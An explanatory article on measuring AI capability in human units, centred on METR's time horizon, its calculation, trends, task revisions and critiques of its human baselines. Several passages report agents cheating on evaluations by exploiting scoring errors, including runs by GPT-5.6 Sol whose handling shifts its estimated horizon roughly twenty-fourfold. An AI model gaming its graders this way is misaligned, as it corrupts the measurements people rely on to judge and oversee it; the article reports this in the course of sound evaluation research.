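# Human time and human baselines as scales of AI capability, and whether they hold across architectures

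## What it means to place a machine on a human scale

A human-referenced scale measures the performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system against what people do on the same tasks. Its unit may be the time an expert needs to finish a task, the score a person reaches in a game, the number of actions a person takes, or the share of people whom the system outperforms. Researchers use such scales to compare AI systems and track progress over time. The best known is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

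Every such scale compares the machine with a human baseline, the recorded performance of people on a task. Their performance depends on who took part and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore lists what a developer should publish along with a baseline: how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the machine's.

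A human unit is appealing because it doesn't depend on the design of the machines being measured. AI systems change their design every few years while people hardly change, so a measurement in human hours should keep its meaning when a new kind of system appears. There has been little chance to test this so far. The systems measured on METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are all language models. A system with a different architecture may have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so it is unclear whether the same measurement for both would mean equal capability.

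### Why benchmark percentages are hard to compare

The usual way to test an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the usual result is the percentage of problems solved. A score of 60% on school arithmetic and a score of 60% on research mathematics have nothing in common but the number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote the dependence on the test down as an equation:

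$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A percentage score therefore depends on the gap between two unknowns, so a strong model on a hard benchmark can get the same 50% as a weak model on an easy one.

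The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so percentage scores there don't distinguish between models. Ho and colleagues give the example of the first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score nearly 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

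Benchmarks saturate quickly, often within months. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best systems' scores were too close together to reveal much about how the systems differed. Developers tend to stop reporting saturated tests. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the entries for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 include no scores for MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, or MATH-500, though both tests were standard a few years earlier. Saturation is only one possible reason, since developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for marketing purposes. Whatever the reason, an old model and a new one may have no test in common.

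Kwa and colleagues also note that the makers of some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, kept only problems that the best language models of the day got wrong. Low scores at launch are therefore partly a result of this filtering. Kwa and colleagues saw no way to compare GPT-2, from 2019, meaningfully with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, using individual benchmarks.

One statistical remedy comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This put all the models on one scale, even where two models had never taken the same test. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, because the equation fits the data equally well if one adds a constant to every capability and every difficulty, or stretches the whole scale and flattens the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues set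 zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande. They concede that a reader learns little from the number alone, so they worked out a conversion from their scale to METR's human time.

A human unit makes a capability score easier to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call anchoring capability in an external scale the key idea of METR's chart. They trace the idea to educational testing, where the Lexile Framework had already tied a unitless measure of reading ability to something a teacher can interpret. Kwa and colleagues credit the researcher Richard Ngo with proposing it for AI. On their scale, GPT-2 is at 2 seconds and o3 is at 110 minutes, so someone who has never heard of either model can see roughly what has changed.

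### Four kinds of human unit

To rate a task in human time, testers have people attempt it and record how long they take. The machine's own speed does not affect the rating. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI system works alone for two hours, and that systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) also uses human time, sorting 753 web search and coding tasks by three expert annotators' estimates of how long a person would need. Its rationale is that human solution time combines reasoning, planning and execution in a single scale.

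When a task is scored in points, like a game or an exam, the tester can state the machine's score relative to a person's. If a practised player gets 100 points in a game and a system gets 150, the system's score is 150% of the human score. A human score can also serve as a pass mark. One part of METR's task collection consists of seven machine-learning problems that people worked on for about eight hours each. An AI system counts as successful there if it matches those people's average score.

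Counting actions suits puzzles and games in which a player must learn the rules by trying things. Suppose a person new to a game completes a level in 40 moves and a machine completes it in 400. They would score the same on the percentage of levels completed, but the machine needed ten times as many moves. A lower count indicates more efficient learning, regardless of how long each move took.

A percentile shows where a machine ranks among people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that calls a system "competent" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. These grades can apply to a single field, as with the Go program AlphaGo. For competitions, which already rank people, *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports a "Beat Ratio",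 the percentage of human contestants on a leaderboard whom an AI agent outperformed.

### Architecture and capability profile

The architecture of an AI system is its basic design. Most current systems are transformer language models, large neural networks trained to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. A chess engine that searches millions of positions has a different architecture, and so does a pocket calculator. Here, the word also covers a new training method when it comes with a new design.

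Every system also has a capability profile, the pattern of its successes and failures across kinds of tasks. A calculator has an extreme one. Finding the square root of an eight-digit number by hand may take a person a quarter of an hour, while the calculator does it without error at the press of a key. But it cannot read a sentence, plan a meal or detect that a calculation is meaningless. It would score far above people in all four units on a test of arithmetic alone, and zero on almost any other test.

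Less extreme machines also have uneven profiles. The essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* compares multiplication, at which computers are vastly better than people, with chess, at which the best programs win easily but by a far smaller margin. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles language models on ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, with up to ten points for each. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, a total that does not show how widely its scores varied. It received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four points for visual processing, and none for storing new long-term memories.

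Researchers call a profile of abilities "jagged" when it is very uneven relative to people's. Human abilities set the scale, so people's own profile is flat by definition. If the scale were based on a calculator's abilities instead, people would look jagged.

### The claim that a human unit is neutral

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) states that human execution time makes it possible "to compare different types of agents on the same capability scale". It presents a framework, developed at Meta, for describing what an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, should be able to do. The framework grades task difficulty by five tiers of human execution time: under a minute, up to an hour, up to a day, up to a week, and more than a week. These tiers count only the time a competent person would spend actively working and exclude waiting.

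The scale covers four types of agent, and those in the same tier are equally capable by its measure. In the tier from an hour to a day, an agent that operates a computer's screen and browser compares prices across online shops, a coding agent builds a basic web application with user accounts, a search agent writes a market analysis, and a humanoid robot assembles a piece of furniture from the instructions.

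D'Oro and colleagues also write that their framework does not dictate a model architecture, and that it holds for a wide class of underlying technologies and physical forms. Together, the two statements amount to a claim that human time is neutral between architectures, but D'Oro and colleagues offer little support for it. They illustrate the tiers with invented examples, report no measurements, and give no argument for their one sentence on comparing agents. Their four types also differ less in architecture than in what they act on, since even the humanoid robots they describe run on language models or variants of them.

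The same idea appears elsewhere in weaker forms. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging such systems, explains that levels of general intelligence concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, takes METR to hope for an "omnibenchmark" that could rate roughly any model on roughly any task by how long people need. METR's own statements are more modest. METR (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, describes the time horizon as a way to turn benchmark results and human calibration data into an intuitive measure of AI capability compared to humans, and adds that it does not apply to every collection of tasks.

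A reader who replied to the critical essay used a thought experiment to explain why neutrality is not obvious. Working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once, limits much of human thinking, so we can learn a good deal about a person's general ability by testing it. The reader then imagined aliens with vastly larger working memories. Their working memories might still differ, but something else would limit their thinking, so we would learn almost nothing from the same test about which of them was more able.

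### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have set out the case for neutrality in full. Stated for human time, it needs four premises.

1. How long a task takes people depends on the task and on the people, and not on the machine. If engineers need an hour to find a certain bug, they need that hour whether the next system to attempt it is a language model or something nobody has built yet.

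2. Tasks that take people longer are harder for the machine. Human duration then puts tasks in order of difficulty for the machine as well as for people, and a system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

3. A reading from one kind of work carries over to other kinds. Testers can time people on only a small sample of the world's tasks, and METR's sample consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Anyone who uses the reading to judge a system's ability in general assumes that it holds outside the sample.

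4. Two systems with the same reading have the same capability for the purposes the reading serves. They need not be alike in every respect. But Kwa and colleagues use the time horizon to forecast when AI systems could automate month-long software projects, and they note that many developers have promised to base their safeguards on measurements of specific capabilities. For uses like these, two systems with equal readings have to be equal in what they can accomplish and in the danger they pose.

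If all four hold, we can plot the first measurement of an entirely new kind of system on the same chart as twenty language models and interpret it in the same way. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, call this comparability "measurement invariance". The argument has the same form for the other units, with a human score, a count of actions or a rank among people in place of the duration.

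The appeal of a human unit comes from the premise about how long people take, which is the only one of the four that doesn't involve the machine. Because the other three do, they could hold for every language model METR has measured and still fail for the next architecture.

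## The task-completion time horizon and how it is calculated

The idea of rating an AI system by the length of human work it can do is older than METR's measurements. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed the term "t-AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence and t is an amount of time. A system is a one-minute AGI if it does better than most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get one minute per task, and a one-month AGI if it does so when they get a month. People could then ask how large t can get before the experts do better, instead of arguing over whether a system is generally intelligent.

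Kwa and colleagues, who also cite Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra for similar ideas, turned this into a measurable but much weaker standard. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, so METR tests systems on a fixed collection, mostly in software. A system only has to complete a task, not beat an expert at it. The time is how long the experts took to finish, rather than a limit they worked under. A system with a one-hour time horizon could fail at nearly everything outside the collection, so it may be far from a one-hour AGI.

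### The tasks

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, most of them from three sources. HCAST, a varied set of software tasks, supplied 97 that take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one, a person finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes about nine minutes. In another, a person studies examples of converted data files, works out the rules and writes a script that applies them, which takes just under an hour. RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour machine learning problems.

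METR wrote the remaining set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), for the paper. Its 66 tasks are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The scale needs tasks this short to measure models like GPT-2, which fail at almost anything longer. One of the paper's main authors concedes in a January 2026 METR note that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, but considers this harmless because the long-run trend looks much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

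A program scores every task automatically, so each task needs a clear criterion of success. Each must also be one coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. In METR's example, solving 1,000 mathematics problems that take an hour each counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share out the problems and finish within the hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Without this rule, short tasks could be combined into a task of any length, and a system could get credit for thousands of hours of work by repeating a task that takes a person minutes.

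### Timing people and running agents

To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it as quickly as they can. These baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Baseliners nearly always succeeded on the SWAA tasks, but on HCAST and RE-Bench they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

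METR counts only successful attempts towards a task's length because, it says, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and METR acknowledges that using such evidence would lengthen the ratings.

When several people succeeded at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow attempt. Switching to the ordinary average would raise the ratings in METR's data by about 25%. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable human attempts, so they estimated the time themselves.

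The AI agent that attempts the tasks is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and a way to act. METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on the main set several times per task, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR used about eight runs per task in its 2025 paper and now uses six. A run also ends if the agent reaches a limit on time or the amount of text it may process.

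METR then marks each run as a success or a failure. Some tasks have only these two outcomes. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST, this is the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs, people find others, and the reviewers change the scores where necessary.

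Finally, METR weights the tasks. Many belong to families of similar tasks, and an agent that does well on one will probably do well on the rest. Kwa and colleagues therefore divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of sixteen, each task gets a quarter of its full weight, so the family has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

### The curve and the horizon

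METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for every task. It fits an S-shaped curve to them for each agent separately:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes people, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is one half, whatever the slope. In base 2, each doubling of $t$ adds 1 to its logarithm. Kwa and colleagues do not specify the base, but the choice affects only the units of $\beta$.

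A computer uses the known human times to find the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the agent's recorded successes and failures. METR's chart plots the resulting $h$.

This is close to the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Both derive from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. An ordinary item response model estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results, so a question is hard if most of them get it wrong. METR instead takes difficulty from the human times and never adjusts it to fit the machines' results. This preserves the unit's meaning, but the curve will fit badly if human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a particular machine.

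Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2, or −1.2, and the predicted success rate is about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and the predicted rate is about 23%. At 16 hours it is about 8%. Because the decline is gradual, the agent can be expected to fail some tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones.

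The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. A probability of 80% means odds of four to one, so $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Dividing by the slope $\beta = 0.6$ gives 2.31 doublings, or a factor of almost 5, so this agent's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The example is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between four and six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7.

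The gap can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The 50% horizon is nearly 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. The new model may have improved at long tasks without becoming more reliable at short ones.

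But both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and whose upper and lower halves mirror each other. If an agent starts to complete a few very long tasks, the fit may flatten the whole curve, which raises the predicted success rates for long tasks and lowers them for short ones. METR warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model improved at tasks near its 20% horizon. Some of the 27 minutes may therefore come from the shape of the curve.

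A more flexible curve would avoid this problem, and Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted one. METR kept the simpler curve partly to make the method easy to understand and partly because it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters. A misfit was already visible in the first paper, where success rates jumped between the SWAA tasks of under a minute and the HCAST tasks of over a minute.

### What the number does not mean

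The horizon is the amount of uninterrupted human labour an agent can replace with a 50% chance of success, not the time the agent spends working. According to METR, agents work faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it, and they have less to look up.

The 50% is also easy to misread, because it could mean that the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks of a given length or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's data for GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore made no difference for most of these tasks, and the horizon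 alone does not show which ones the agent can do.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over all their two-hour tasks. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, because errors would have serious consequences or be hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can automate, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out.

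The 99% horizon for such work would be useful to know, but METR considers it impossible to measure with anything like its present task collection. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with mistakes in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas a person who works on something for months normally has to collaborate with others. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks behind the January 2026 note involves repeated interaction with a person.

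### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. They plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The end points alone give nearly the same result. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, which is almost twelve doublings in a little over six years.

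The improvement came partly from better logical reasoning, use of tools and handling of mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that did not work. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, though it gave up too early in 16.

The confidence intervals come from a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample at random from the existing task families, tasks and runs, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeats the calculation. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For the doubling time, the interval is 166 to 240 days. For a single model's time horizon, it has usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, so an estimate of one hour is compatible with anything from half an hour to two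 hours.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates because the models' errors are shared. If the task collection contains unusually easy tasks for their length, all the models get horizons that are too long, and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. Language models share these errors because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. A system with a very different capability profile might find other tasks easy, and its errors would then not cancel out against those of language models. Comparing it with a language model would be less certain than comparing two language models, even if all the estimates had equally wide intervals.

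*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) independently repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which could also distort the doubling time.

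Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that the horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The forecast assumes that growth remains exponential. METR reports that an exponential curve fits the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has no evidence of a slowdown. There is also an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. A system that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The January 2026 note's main author finds this a good argument but doubts that it helps much with dates. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing one assumption about how quickly successive doublings get easier can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

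### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the first collection, by then known as Time Horizon 1 or TH1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation system from the UK AI Security Institute.

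METR remeasured 14 models with the new collection, TH1.1. The table shows the 50% time horizons of five of them in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

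The models were the same in both columns, yet GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% and the first GPT-4's fell 35%. The new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so chance could account for many of the differences. But METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that TH1.1 therefore measures a slightly different quantity. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it says the update showed how important it is to define which tasks the collection should represent.

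The harness had a smaller effect. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both its own evaluation system and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in METR's system, where o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122, but METR did not find the difference in the model's task scores statistically significant.

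The trend line became steeper because the older models' estimated time horizons fell and the newer models' rose. The doubling time fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR did not remeasure the three oldest models and used their TH1 readings in both calculations.

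Differences in doubling time add up quickly. Horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years if they double every 109 days, and nearly three hundredfold if they double every 89 days. The choice of period used to estimate the trend matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about five doublings short of a one-month horizon as measured by TH1.1. Later models would reach that horizon by the summer of 2028 at the pace since 2019, or by early 2027 at the pace since 2024.

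### The ceiling

METR can locate an agent's horizon only if its collection includes tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, because the agent's successes set a rough lower limit and its failures a rough upper one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Once an agent completes most of these long tasks, few failures remain to constrain the upper end of the curve.

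The result becomes unstable when the curve extends past the longest tasks anyone attempted. If an agent completes 21 of 30 eight-hour tasks (70%), and these are the longest in the collection, the formula with a slope of 0.6 puts its horizon at about 21 hours. Three more successes raise the rate to 80% and the horizon to about 40 hours. With a flatter slope of 0.4, the same 24 successes give a horizon of 88 hours.

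Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." He concludes that the new model was better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much or whether progress had really sped up.

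Small decisions in the analysis also started to matter more. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on extreme values that keeps a fitted curve from following chance variation too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The readings in the table above predate the correction. On 8 May, the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task collection.

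In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Reviewers can count such a run as a failure because the model did not do the task, count it as a success because it met the scoring criterion, or leave it out. A few disputed runs would hardly move the curve if many tasks were beyond the model's reach, but if the model can do nearly all the tasks, those runs can determine where the curve crosses 50%. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take more than a year to cover even if the horizon doubled every 89 days.

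### The tasks of November 2026

METR's remedy was to add longer tasks. It presented the new collection, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper covers only the capabilities that could speed up AI research and development.

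The new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgment than at coding.

Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but they also make human times harder to obtain. Having ten people attempt one 100-hour task would take 1,000 hours, about 40% of all the human work behind the 2025 paper. If half of them failed, as people did on HCAST and RE-Bench, only five completion times would be left to average. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates of how long people would take.

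## Whose time counts: people, context and missing measurements

The first premise in the case for a neutral human scale is that a task's length depends on the task and on people, not on the machine. Few would dispute that, but it leaves open which people to time. An engineer who maintains a program every day may fix a fault in it within five minutes, while a capable newcomer may need more than an hour. METR has to choose which time to use, and every system's time horizon depends on that choice.

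### The people behind the times

METR chose baseliners who know the field but have little or no prior knowledge of the particular task, so it compares them to new hires and freelance contractors. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

Most of their times come from HCAST. The full set has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that 140 baseliners made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, or about four each. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and voices so that reviewers could check for cheating, and discarded attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool.

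METR timed the rest of its original collection differently. Its own employees did the very short SWAA tasks, and the timer started only after they had read the general instructions. METR did this because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds to every attempt. On RE-Bench, METR let people use AI tools, which may have raised the score an agent has to match.

An HCAST time also includes work that has little to do with the task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. A language model reads a page in moments and rarely needs such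 reminders, so part of the rated length doesn't make the task harder for it.

### Familiarity with the work

To see how much familiarity matters, Kwa and colleagues took several real problems from one of METR's code repositories, recorded how long its maintainers needed to solve them, and then gave some of the same problems to outside contractors. The maintainers graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work.

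In the four cases with both times, the maintainers needed 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors 69 to 113 minutes. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The smallest gap is the least reliable, because that contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

If this gap applied to METR's whole collection, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be between 7 and 24 minutes in maintainers' time. It probably doesn't, because METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from four problems with one contractor each. But METR accepts that its times probably overestimate how long experts take to do equivalent work in their own jobs. Kwa and colleagues also think the baseliners are much better than the average software engineer, so their times would underestimate how long that engineer needs.

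GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same repository problems, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The simplest problem for the maintainers, adding short comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and none of the models' roughly 30 runs fully succeeded.

This supports METR's choice of reference group, at least for these models. But the contractors often had trouble because they didn't know the tools and statistical techniques that the repository used, whereas the models knew these but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase. It may therefore be partly a coincidence that contractor time predicted the models' success. A system that could keep an entire repository in context might solve many of these problems easily, even those that take a contractor a long time.

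### Attempts that failed

METR ignores failed human attempts when it sets a task's length. Nearly half of all attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, or more than a third by the lower total that Kwa and colleagues give in an appendix.

Suppose three people attempt a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four, and the third gives up after six. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2 hours 50 minutes. But the third person would have needed more than six hours, if they could have finished at all. Even counting their time as only six hours would raise the geometric mean to about 3 hours 38 minutes, 28% longer.

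METR had reasons to drop the failed attempts. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted, which doesn't happen to machines. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. If someone quits after 20 minutes for that reason, their time is almost no evidence of how long the task takes.

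Still, the rule makes the agents' horizons too short. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, and negligible on SWAA, where almost nobody failed. Only the newer models make much progress on the long tasks, so Kwa and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated the pace of improvement.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners, as they would for an AI system. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, o3, at 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because so many baseliners gave up for reasons of pay.

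*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless uses these failures to define a new measure, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the baseliners. This is the point where the model's success curve crosses theirs. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the essay suggests that models will reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

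Much of the difference may arise because, when two curves fall at similar rates, a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. With METR's formula and slopes of 0.6 for the model and 0.4 for people, each doubling of the model's horizon moves the crossing point by three doublings. If people failed because another task paid better, the crossing point depends on METR's pay scheme as well as on human ability.

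### Recruitment and pay

Witkin thinks the human times are the weakest part of METR's work. METR recruited HCAST's baseliners mainly through its employees' professional network. Witkin estimates that the average task in the 2025 paper had about three successful attempts, many of them by the same people. He argues that nobody can generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers at large.

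He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more the longer they took. They were paid between $50 and $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

These bonuses weaken the objection. Suppose a task takes two hours on average and pays $100 an hour. Someone who finishes it fastest, in an hour and a half, earns $150 in wages and $300 in bonuses, or $300 an hour. Someone who takes three hours and isn't the fastest earns $400, or about $133 an hour. Working slowly pays more only for people who have nothing else to do, and Kwa and colleagues observed people abandoning tasks to get to others. Abandoned tasks would make METR's times too short, whereas Witkin's concern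 is that they are too long.

METR answered many of its critics in January 2026, though without naming Witkin. It agreed that the choice of people matters and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. It also accepted that most tasks have few measured times, but considered this statistically acceptable because adding random errors to the times hardly changed its results. Replying to a post by an HCAST contributor, Thomas Kwa said that cost limited the number of tasks. He said METR made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, and had already spent more than $150,000.

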